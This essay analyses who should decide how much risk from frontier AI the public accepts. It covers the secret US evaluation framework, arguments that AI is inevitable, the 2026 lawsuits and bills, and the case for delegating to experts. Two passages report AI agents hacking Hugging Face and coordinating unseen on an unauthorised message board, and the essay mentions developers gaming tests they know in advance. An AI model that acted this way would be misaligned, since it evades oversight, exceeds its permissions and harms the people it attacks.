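One reason to want a public limit is that a developer doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose a release is worth $2 billion to a company, a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, and the company could lose at most the $100 billion it is worth. It breaks even when

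probability of catastrophe = 2 ÷ 100 = 2%.

If the benefit to society is also $2 billion, society breaks even at a risk of 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2%. The company would then accept ten times as much risk as the public should, even if its managers were honest and its tests were perfect.

The numbers are invented, and the gap would vanish if society gained ten times as much from the model as the company did, which is possible for something as useful as a medical breakthrough. Managers may also care about more than profit. But the clauses on competitors in the companies' policies fit the argument fairly well. When a rival releases a dangerous model, the developer loses more by waiting, but the release reduces the extra harm from the developer's own model only if attackers can use the rival's model for the same purpose.

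### The unpublished American framework

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June gave officials 60 days to produce the classified benchmark and set the threshold that makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet that threshold. By the same deadline, officials also had to produce a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before anyone else outside the company, and officials would help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

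Officials finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. The order did not designate the framework as classified, but when reporters asked about this, a White House official replied that it didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials had already shown a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and taken their comments.

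On 4 August officials went through the document with a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The same day, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had called the secrecy "baffling". People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covered closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but defined neither term clearly. It excluded open models, which anyone can download, although The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* later reported that the administration was considering adding them.

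Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. A week later, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument that secrecy favours the largest developers, because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. The government soon released 132 pages of related records, but had blacked out nearly everything except a few names. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of the pages.

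In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement about producing documents. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in all. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the index that came with the refusal lists a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited a draft of the executive order as the framework's legal basis and withheld that draft too.

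One ground for withholding the framework was a national security exemption, which applies only to classified information. In August the official had spoken as if the framework were unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or classified only parts of it, or the remark may have been careless.

The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming trusted partners whom officials had cleared to use a model before its release. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that companies propose customers and officials approve them. The official denial that the White House approves releases is therefore harder to accept at face value, although approving early customers is a narrower power than approving a release.

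The framework was still secret when Bot Mutiny reported on 6 November, and there is no sign that the government had published it by early December. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. Even if Protect Democracy wins, the victory could come too late for many decisions, because developers release new models every few weeks or months and officials may use the framework each time.

### Secrecy and expertise

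Some secrecy about testing is sensible. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker might learn which weaknesses worry the government most. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some secrecy may be unavoidable. Defenders of the decision also say the framework will keep changing as the technology develops.

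Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours new technology, grants that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." This seems right, since publishing the rules for choosing trusted partners wouldn't reveal any test questions. A document that changes can also carry a date and a version number, as METR's methods do. The case for secrecy is stronger for the partners' names, which might reveal companies' customers or give attackers a list of targets.

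Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a way to have the benchmark checked while keeping it secret. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, whose staff can handle classified work and don't depend on developers for money, would assess the standards, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. These changes would make errors easier to catch, but voters still wouldn't know how much danger the standard allowed.

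The comparison with METR suggests that secrecy prevents challenges more effectively than expertise does. The time horizon involves logistic curves and confidence intervals, but the critic could count the 14 tasks because METR had published the data. The American framework is seven pages long and probably much easier to read, but even specialists can't challenge it because it is secret. Protect Democracy makes the wider point in its complaint that Congress can't oversee terms it hasn't seen and courts can't review an action they can't identify.

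Because the framework is secret, people now argue about whether the government should publish it. Lawyers and campaigners can join that argument without knowing anything about hacking, but outsiders can't say whether 30 days is long enough for the tests officials run, or whether the threshold is too high.

Expertise still narrows a dispute, though less obviously, because people who discuss the time horizon mostly argue about sample sizes and curve-fitting, and seldom about how capable a model the public should accept. Critics of scientization complain that people without technical training drop out of such debates. A company can then defend a release by defending its test, and a critic who has no better test seems to have nothing to add.

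The reply is that without measurement there would be even less to dispute. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the company published a 37-page technical report. The independent groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. Until then, critics could say only that something alarming had happened. With those figures, anyone could ask why so many agents had been able to communicate unnoticed, and Protect Democracy could ask whether the government's secret tests looked for that behaviour.

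The reply is a convincing case for publishing measurements, but it does little to settle who should set the pass mark. NICE's cost per QALY shows that measuring can be separated from setting the limit. Few voters could calculate the cost, but voters can follow an argument about whether the limit should be £30,000 or £35,000. AI developers rarely offer a comparable number. They could state, for instance, how many more beginners out of a hundred may succeed at a dangerous task with a model's help before they would withhold the model. The figure would be crude, and experts would dispute the test behind it, but people who had never read the test could still object to the figure.

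### Verdicts on the six choices

These verdicts compare early December 2026 with the years before 2023, when a developer could keep its whole testing process private. The European column applies to developers that have signed the Code's safety and security chapter.

| Choice | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Newly opened: the Code names four kinds of risk. | Newly opened for the focus on hacking; hidden for what counts as a national security risk. |
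| Who has to comply | Newly opened: the Act sets a public compute threshold, which the Commission can amend. | Hidden: taking part is voluntary, but officials classified the threshold. |
| How to measure danger | Hidden in part: developers choose tests and report to the AI Office, but publish at most a summary. | Hidden: officials classified the benchmark. |
| How much risk to accept | Not moved: developers set the level, though the Commission can reject it. | Not moved on paper; hidden where officials press a company to hold back a model. |
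| What happens at the line | Newly opened: developers can't proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable, and the Commission can restrict a model. | Hidden: officials clear early users by private message. |
| Who may change the rule | Newly opened for the Code, which the AI Office can update; not moved for each company's own risk levels. | Hidden: officials can revise the framework without telling the public. |

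## Claims of necessity and the state of public debate

Safety institutes, compute thresholds, scaling policies and evaluations mostly affect how carefully companies build advanced AI. They hardly address whether companies should build it at all, or how fast. One way to avoid that question is to say that nobody has a choice, which is called discursive depoliticization. In AI policy, people usually do this by claiming that advanced AI is inevitable, that rivalry with China leaves no alternative, or that safety has one technically correct answer.

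### Inevitability

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the claim that advanced AI is inevitable to 1961, when the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularised the idea that AI was bound to overtake human intelligence. The paper also cites research from 2022 that found policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany describing AI as an inevitable, disruptive force.

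Anyone who accepts the claim that an AI system is certain to be built has ruled out refusing to build it, which weakens the case for a ban. The only remaining options are to test the system and prepare for it, so the claim also favours evaluations and scaling policies.

In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies and their investors benefit from the claim that AI is inevitable. Believers can keep postponing the date when the promised AI will arrive without giving up the prediction. The claim also makes risky investments look necessary and local setbacks to a data centre look temporary. This is plausible, but they support it with argument rather than data, and they extend it even to asking affected communities to help design an AI system, which they think reinforces the belief that the system is coming. If support and criticism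 both help the industry, it is hard to imagine what evidence could count against the theory.

### Rivalry with China

President Trump is the most powerful person to invoke the race. In January 2025, the month he revoked Biden's order and its compute threshold, he issued another order about the need to "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI. In September 2026 he told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The White House was wary of any measure that might put American companies at a disadvantage to Asian rivals.

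This argument rules out slowing American development unless China slows down too. It therefore supports company self-regulation over licences and federal compute thresholds.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that the US government could slow American companies now, without waiting for a treaty. They think this would also slow China, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy.

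The effect of an American slowdown on the lead over China depends on how much of China's progress relies on America's. If American companies worked at half speed for a year, they would make six months' progress. If Chinese companies made a full year's progress in that time, the American lead would shrink by six months. If half of China's progress depended on America's, Chinese companies would make nine months' progress and the lead would shrink by three. These figures are invented, and the true share is uncertain, but they show that the claim of "no alternative" leaves out a choice about how much of the lead to give up for more time.

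Lifland and colleagues also describe how a slowdown might work. The government could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5% for everything else, including secret work on better models. Or it could let companies automate their research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group spent about a week on these proposals and calls them tentative. They show that there are alternatives to discuss, but not that any of them would work.

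### One correct answer

Few people say outright that AI safety has one technically correct answer, but they are more likely to imply it by proposing that experts settle the matter. In May 2023, as Vertesi and colleagues recount, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked senators for a new agency that would license developers and set safety standards. Such an agency might be a good idea, but treating its standards as purely technical rules out public argument about how much danger to accept. The same assumption can justify leaving that question to a safety institute or an evaluation.

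Some campaigners also believe in a single answer, though theirs is political. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity, wants governments to be able to halt its development worldwide. This position rules out the more modest precautions in company policies. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, by contrast, believes more technology can solve any material problem, so he opposes nearly all regulation.

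The British government's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

Even a perfect method would leave a choice about risk. The regime that Lifland and colleagues like best would set a maximum, and their example is a risk of human extinction or a similar disaster below 1% a month for each company. Over a year, a constant risk of 1% a month adds up to

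1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%.

Most people would presumably want a far lower limit than that.

### Whether such language closes debate

*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 English-language texts about AI, most of them from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Enthusiasts wrote 13, "catastrophists" wrote 10, and critics of both wrote five. The other three presented several views. The researchers looked for recurring themes, compared the texts' claims with AI research, and asked what those claims implied for democratic decisions. They treat "AI" as what the historian Reinhart Koselleck called a mobilising concept, a word that people use both to describe a future and to help bring it about.

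They found four themes:

- **Human nature.** Writers compare human and machine intelligence, and describe "humanity" as a single group with the same stake in AI. This hides the fact that some workers and communities have more to lose than others.
- **Agency.** Writers describe AI as acting by itself and people as reacting to it, so nobody seems responsible for having built it.
- **Economics.** Enthusiasts treat free competition as the natural way to develop technology, while catastrophists want regulation mainly for existential threats.
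- **Time.** AI is speeding towards a known destination, so somebody must act immediately, and democratic debate seems too slow.

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues conclude that this kind of talk turns AI into a political subject while discouraging the public from taking part. The texts support the first claim better than the second. The researchers chose prominent texts by hand, so their counts don't show how common each view is. They also didn't study readers or legislators, so they can't show that anyone gave up on a choice after reading that AI was unstoppable.

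The study's technical argument, that predictions of rapid progress had little foundation, has aged badly. It relies on evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems published after its training. By 2026, some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated without permission, and METR had found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before. But the study's political argument doesn't depend on AI being slow or weak, because people still have to decide who should control a fast and powerful technology.

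Oldenburg and Papyshev used an even smaller sample, with one text for each of three camps: a 2025 statement by MIRI, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. For each text they asked what future it favoured, whose values it put first, what role it gave to science, and how much power people had to change course. They found all three deterministic because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy.

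This definition of determinism is loose because it also covers warnings that call for a decision, such as "The bridge will collapse unless the council repairs it." MIRI wants governments to stop superintelligence, and DAIR says that people may refuse to build a harmful system, so both clearly think there is a choice. Andreessen fits the label better because he dismisses almost every alternative to free markets. Oldenburg and Papyshev also see deterministic ideas in official policy, including Biden's compute threshold, but say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. Interviews with the officials who wrote the policies might show whether the manifestos influenced them.

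### Public dispute in 2026

If expert instruments had closed down the debate, public dispute should have shrunk as they multiplied. In 2026 it seems to have grown.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but they did not promise to use them. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the appeal came partly from people who run the companies.

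In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger measure. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, although some employees of AI companies supported it. The Democrats won back control of Congress in November, which makes some regulation more likely, but Trump could still veto this bill.

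The bill would politicize the decision to ban superintelligence by having Congress make it, but would delegate decisions about applying the ban to the agency, advised by a board of experts. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Officials would therefore have to decide which tasks count and which humans to compare the system with, as evaluators already do.

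On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, and asked a San Francisco court to halt the development of new models. The nonprofits argue that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable" (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They sued under a California law against unfair business practices, and their complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI (Bot Mutiny 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*). No court had ruled by 13 November. A judge could decide only whether these practices break the law, not whether the public wants them.

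The nonprofits also quote AI companies' warnings about catastrophe as evidence against the companies. Vertesi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that talk of existential risk helps these companies by presenting them as best placed to prevent it.

When Andy Burnham announced his four principles on 30 November, he said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". The Prime Minister's Office says he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. According to Byrne's transcript, he also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But he is also giving experts more to do, as the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

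The four proposals would give the decision to different people.

| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| July | Develop ways to slow AI research | Governments, through an international effort |
| 23 September | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Congress, then a new federal agency |
| 12 November | Stop five companies from developing new models | A California court |
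| 30 November | Agree four principles for controlling AI | G20 governments, with independent experts checking developers |

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues use a common definition of politicization, which requires an issue to attract attention, draw in more people and divide opinion. AI meets the first two conditions fairly clearly. It also divides opinion, though not neatly by party. Sanders attended an AI conference alongside Republicans, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. During the year, Sanders and the nonprofits also used urgency to demand a decision, which counts against the idea that urgency leaves no room for democratic argument.

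Opinion surveys suggest that public concern about AI rose before Britain founded its institute, Biden's order set a compute threshold and Anthropic published its scaling policy. In November 2021, the Pew Research Center found that 37% of 10,260 American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 52% of 11,201 adults in the summer of 2023 and 50% of 5,023 in June 2025. Concern stayed roughly level after 2023 as governments and companies adopted more of these instruments, and the two-point fall could easily be due to chance. So the instruments didn't cause the rise, but they don't seem to have reassured people much. These surveys predate the events of 2026, and someone can worry about AI without taking part in any dispute over it.

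### Delegated and disputed at the same time

Wood and Flinders argue that an issue can pass out of ministers' control and still provoke fierce public argument, as IVF and Herceptin did. The record of 2026 broadly supports them, since dispute grew as expert instruments multiplied. American officials kept their testing framework secret and left most release decisions to companies, but employees, senators and nonprofits still argued over whether the companies should continue. In Britain, the expert institute helped start the argument, because the prime minister used its letter to open what he called a "new conversation".

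This test is imperfect, however. Governments had delegated much less than in the case of NICE, since companies already made most of the decisions. AI also became more capable and caused alarming incidents during the same year, which probably provoked more debate than any instrument. Without the instruments, the dispute might have been even larger. A yearly count of newspaper articles and parliamentary debates, like the one Wood made for Herceptin, would be better evidence than four prominent events.

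The proposals on AI in 2026 ranged from self-policing to prison sentences, so the debate wasn't narrow like the loud debate about immigration in Wood's example. But the four proposals focus more on catastrophe and loss of control than on discrimination or working conditions. In June, Sanders had raised the question of who profits from AI when he proposed a public wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

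### Real constraints and denials of choice

A defender of the race argument would be right to object that competition is real, and that it is unfair to treat everyone who mentions it as trying to close the debate. Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down, and the table shows how well the first company does.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
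| Company races | 4 | 1 |

The company does better by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get a payoff of 1 each, although both would have got 3 by slowing down together. A manager who says "we can't afford to slow down alone" is therefore telling the truth.

But a government could fine any company that races. If the fine were worth more than 1 point, each company would do better by slowing down, whatever its rival did. The constraint is therefore real for a manager but much weaker for a legislature. It is stronger between America and China, because no government can fine both. They would need an agreement that each could check, unless Lifland and colleagues are right that America could slow China by slowing itself.

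The same fact about competition can therefore be used to argue either that slowing down is impossible or that a common rule is needed. To tell a reasoned constraint from a denial of choice, it helps to ask who faces the constraint, what evidence would show that it had weakened, who could remove it, and how the speaker responds when somebody offers to do so. A company that blames its rivals but opposes every rule that would also bind them is probably using the constraint as an excuse, although it may have good reasons to oppose a particular rule.

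The employees' letter does well by these standards. Its signatories say that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask for the tools that would let everyone slow down together. Claims of inevitability do badly, because if nobody can prevent something, there is nobody to ask for a different decision. Forecasts avoid this problem, because someone can say that superintelligence will probably arrive within five years under current policies and still want to change those policies.

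Trump's argument falls somewhere in between. The rivalry with China is real, and Swenson reports that he is open to more guardrails. But his aim of staying ahead doesn't specify how large a lead America needs. If the White House gave a figure and said what kind of agreement with China it would accept, people could debate whether the lead was large enough to give up some of it for safety.

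## When taking a choice out of politics is justified

Depoliticizing a choice is not necessarily wrong. Few people want members of parliament to decide criminal trials, or the governing party to draw constituency boundaries. The case for keeping politicians away from some decisions comes partly from economists, who worry that governments will break their promises, and partly from philosophers of democracy, who worry about what elections tempt politicians to do.

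### Promises that a government will want to break

The economists' case rests on the time-inconsistency problem, which goes back to *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). A government that chooses the best policy at each moment can do badly, even if everyone shares its goal, because people act now on what they expect the government to do later.

Besides inflation, Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people believed that the government would never pay for dams, they wouldn't build there. But they know that it will protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and army engineers then put up the dams. Each of the government's decisions is right given the houses, but Kydland and Prescott explain that nothing makes later officials consider how their expected behaviour affects people who are deciding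 today. A government that vows never to rescue a reckless bank has a similar problem, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives bank regulation as one of its examples.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could apply to AI. A developer is planning a model that would earn it $5 billion and bring the public $10 billion in benefits. It can spend $2 billion to build safeguards into the model during training. The safeguards would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.6% to 0.1%, and the expected loss from $6 billion to $1 billion. The government vows to block any model that lacks them.

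| What happens | Developer gets ($ billion) | Public gets ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds safeguards, government allows release | 5 − 2 = 3 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Developer skips safeguards, government gives way | 5 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Developer skips safeguards, government blocks the model | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the developer skips the safeguards and finishes the model. The public gets nothing if the government keeps its word and gains $4 billion on average if the government backs down, so the government backs down. The developer can predict this before training starts, and it skips the safeguards because doing so leaves it with $5 billion rather than $3 billion. The public ends up with $4 billion when it could have had $9 billion.

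Now suppose a law requires the block and ministers have no power to waive it. Skipping the safeguards would earn the developer nothing, so it builds them, and officials never have to block anything. The developer doesn't even have to be certain that the government will hold firm. If it thinks the chance of a block is q, it will build the safeguards when

5(1 − q) < 3, or q > 40%.

The argument applies only to some dangerous models. If the expected loss without safeguards were $12 billion, the government would want to block the model even without a rule requiring it to. A fine of more than $2 billion for skipping the safeguards would also persuade the developer to adopt them, and the government would have no reason to regret collecting it. Binding ministers by rule makes most sense when a developer couldn't pay a large enough fine, or when its rivals' investors would willingly cover one.

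A binding rule can also be harmful in an emergency. Suppose it requires six months of testing before any release, a delay that normally makes little difference to the public. Then a pandemic begins, and having the model immediately would be worth an extra $40 billion in earlier treatments. If the chance of such an emergency is p, the public gets an average of 4 + 40p billion dollars from a government free to decide each case, and $9 billion from the strict rule. The two are equal when p = 5/40, or 12.5%. If emergencies are more likely than that, the public is better off with a government that decides each case, even though it can't keep its promises.

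With a 10% chance of a pandemic, a rule with an exception for pandemics would bring the public 9 + 4 = $13 billion on average, compared with $9 billion under the strict rule and $8 billion with no rule. A developer that skipped the safeguards and hoped for a pandemic could expect only $0.5 billion. However, if developers came to expect the exception to apply more than 60% of the time, they would skip the safeguards again.

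### Who should keep the promise

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied this reasoning to regulation. In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility*, Majone (1996) argues that democracies need "non-majoritarian institutions", such as courts and independent agencies, which don't answer directly to voters. A new parliament can repeal its predecessor's promises, and a minister with an election next year has reason to prefer benefits that arrive soon. Officials who never face an election can keep promises that ministers can't. In related work, Majone limited the argument to policies that aim to make people in general better off, and left decisions that mainly take from some people and give to others with elected politicians.

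Politicians usually prefer to delegate to people who share their aims, but Gilardi (2007) points out in *Same, But Different* that this defeats the purpose when they want to make a promise believable. The official must not share the politician's temptation to break the promise, and the politician must have no opportunity to influence the decision. An AI agency that also had the job of attracting investment in AI would fail the first condition, and one whose staff reported informally to a president's office would fail the second.

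*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini 2004) assumes that politicians want to win elections and officials want to look competent to future employers. In its model, officials do better when a task depends more on technical ability than on effort, or when powerful interest groups have a lot at stake. Politicians do better when the public's wishes may change, or when somebody has to compensate the losers. AI safety is highly technical and a few rich companies have a lot at stake in it, which favors officials, but the public has hardly begun to decide what it wants, which favors politicians.

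Alesina and Tabellini also predict that politicians will keep the tasks that win votes or campaign contributions and delegate those that might go badly wrong, so that someone else takes the blame. A minister's eagerness to delegate decisions about dangerous AI is therefore poor evidence that delegating them is a good idea.

### Pettit's democratic case

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) thinks that some depoliticization makes a country more democratic. He starts from the principle that nobody should judge their own cause, which is why many countries let a commission draw electoral boundaries. He also considers public anger. In the 1988 American presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, over a terrible crime committed by Willie Horton, a prisoner on temporary release. The state's crime figures compared well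 with those elsewhere, but one vivid case had more influence. Pettit would have a commission set sentencing guidelines based on the costs and benefits to the whole community. A single frightening AI incident or a single spectacular cure found with AI could distort policy in much the same way.

Pettit also worries about lobbying, because the few people who gain a lot from a policy organise better than the many who each lose a little. AI releases fit this pattern closely, since a handful of companies stand to gain billions while everyone else bears a small share of the risk. To counter lobbying, Pettit recommends a deliberative poll rather than an expert agency. Organisers bring together a random sample of perhaps 300 citizens, give them information and time to discuss the issue, and then ask what they think.

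Pettit compares citizens to newspaper editors, rather than equating democracy with carrying out the people's collective will, which would make these arrangements undemocratic. Editors don't write the articles, but they can reject or change them, and writers hold back from things they know the editors won't accept. Elections help a country find policies the public would support, and the right to contest decisions helps it get rid of policies that serve only one faction. Parliament should let commissions work independently but keep ultimate control of them.

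Pettit's defence therefore covers taking a choice out of politics only if citizens can still challenge the people who then make it, even when those people are experts.

### The case against

Pettit assumes that public debate will produce some reasons that everyone accepts as relevant, even if people weigh them differently. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000) rejects the hope of a rational consensus built on such reasons. *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* argues that some conflicts between values have no rational solution and that every consensus leaves somebody out. Mouffe thinks that even procedures are never neutral, because they rest on shared habits and commitments. She argues that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them.

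She warns that people who find no real disagreement in politics become apathetic, or turn to religious and ethnic loyalties that are much harder to bargain over. She insists that closing a discussion is itself a decision, and that one "should never refuse to bear responsibility by invoking the commands of general rules". An official who responded to a disaster by noting that the model was below the legal compute threshold would be refusing responsibility in this way.

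The French philosopher Jacques Rancière is more concerned with who gets to take part. In *Disagreement* (1995) he retells how the Roman plebeians withdrew to the Aventine hill. The patricians saw no point in negotiating, because they didn't regret the plebeians' absence from public life or even recognise the plebeians' sounds as speech. For Rancière, politics happens when people whom nobody counts as participants act as equals and make others listen. Government by experts and consensus prevents this by settling in advance who has a stake. The White House did something similar when it discussed its draft testing framework with a few large developers and kept it from everyone else.

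Neither philosopher says how a government should deal with the flood plain. Mouffe's position leaves some room for agencies. She accepts that a democracy needs some shared commitment to liberty and equality, and that adversaries can compromise if they see the compromise as temporary. An agency with a limited mandate could be such a compromise. Her objection applies at least as strongly to a company that decides in private, so it doesn't support leaving decisions about AI releases to the developers.

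The economists' case is more vulnerable to a narrower objection, that experts can measure a danger but have no special authority on how much of it other people should bear. Adding the benefits and expected losses together, as the worked example did, already involves a judgment on that question, particularly if one group gets the benefits and another would suffer the harm. Someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with strangers' lives for money might reject even the safer model. Kydland and Prescott could set such disputes aside because they assumed an agreed goal.

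### Central banking and AI safety compared

The two camps disagree mostly about four questions concerning the task to be delegated. On all four, central banking, the usual model for delegation, is better suited to it than AI safety is.

| Question | Central banking | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Do people agree on the goal? | Mostly. Many governments set a public inflation target. | In part. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but there is no agreed limit on risk. |
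| Can outsiders see how well the body performs? | Yes. Statisticians publish inflation figures every month. | Seldom. Disasters are rare and much of the evidence is secret. |
| Can the body reverse its errors? | It can change interest rates at its next meeting, though a recession does lasting harm. | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can recall downloaded copies. |
| Is the body independent of those it judges? | Fairly. It doesn't need commercial banks' permission to measure inflation. | Not very. British and American testers rely on developers for access. |

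People don't fully agree on the goal of monetary policy. Alesina and Tabellini admit that monetary policy also moves money between debtors and creditors, but they think most people would still want a central bank to control inflation. By contrast, they would leave foreign policy to politicians, and they note that Americans' preferences on it changed sharply after the attacks of 11 September 2001. AI safety currently looks more like foreign policy, but people agree on some parts of it, such as not helping amateurs make biological weapons. Those parts are the best candidates for a binding rule.

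The difficulty of seeing results is probably the most serious difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful regulator would keep the chance of disaster to 0.1% a year, and a careless one would let it rise to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is

careful: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%
careless: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%.

Voters could learn almost nothing about a regulator's competence from ten years without an accident. Some economists would see this as a reason to rely on experts. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole find that unelected officials are most useful when the public is poorly informed and learns slowly whether a decision was good, because elected politicians are then tempted to do what is popular. But slow feedback also makes incompetent experts hard to identify, so people would have to judge experts by their reasoning and their handling of near misses.

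The risk of irreversible harm can support both taking a choice out of politics and keeping it there. It strengthens the case for committing in advance, because a government that gives way once may never get another chance. It also strengthens the claim of the people at risk to have a say beforehand, since voting the decision-makers out after a catastrophe wouldn't undo the damage. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment.

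In Alesina and Tabellini's model, officials work hard because they want to impress future employers. This is a problem for independence in AI safety, because the best-paid future employer for a specialist in testing advanced AI is often a developer. A developer may be impressed by rigour, but it may also be reluctant to hire someone who blocked its model. Central bankers sometimes leave for commercial banks too, but an interest rate applies to the whole economy and rarely determines whether one firm's product succeeds.

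### Conditions for a defensible instrument

These differences support delegating less to an AI safety body than governments delegate to central banks, and surrounding it with more checks.

Elected politicians should set its mandate in a public decision that covers which harms to prevent and how much risk to accept. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law for rules on delegating some of this work to AI systems, and several of the rules also suit human experts. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be especially explicit about questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that an AI system might do the technical work behind a risk threshold while an accountable human decides whether to accept it.

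Even if legislators don't understand the subject well enough to choose a sensible number themselves, they could choose between options once experts had worked out the consequences of each and a deliberative poll had shown what informed citizens would tolerate. They might still choose badly, but voters would know who was responsible.

Next, the body should publish its reasons. Caputo notes that judges who can't assess the science can still check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification it thought of later. Detailed reasons could reveal a model's capabilities to an attacker, so the body could publish its rule, its decision and a summary, and let a court or a committee of legislators read the rest in private. The public would have to trust those readers, which is a drawback, but a much smaller one than having to trust a process whose rules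 are secret.

There should also be a route of appeal. Critics of divided government argue that each additional body with a veto makes gridlock more likely, a claim Pettit sets out to rebut in *Dispersing Power within the State*. For AI, a simple precaution is to keep an order against a model in force until the appeal ends, so that a developer can't delay it by suing. A more awkward problem is that developers are better placed to appeal than the people a released model puts at risk. A developer whose model is blocked has billions of dollars at stake and plenty of lawyers, while those people may not even know that officials approved the model. A fair system would let groups representing them challenge an approval, and might have to pay for the groups' experts.

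An independent body needs a secure budget, a legal right to examine models, and rules that stop its members from judging a past or likely future employer. Arguably, hardly anyone understands the most advanced models without having worked for a company that makes them, so a ban on hiring such people would leave the body without the knowledge it needs. Keeping them out of cases that involve their old company would sacrifice less expertise, but with so few leading developers, some cases could still be short of experts.

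A review date would stop a temporary compromise from becoming permanent by neglect. It would also weaken the commitment, because a developer might skip the safeguards in the hope that the rule would lapse before its model was ready, just as someone might buy land on a flood plain shortly before a building ban expired. Legislators can reduce this risk by applying any relaxation only to models whose training begins after the review. Governments sometimes take back delegated powers even without a scheduled review (Thatcher, 2022, *Reversing delegation*), but scheduling one at least lets everyone prepare their arguments.

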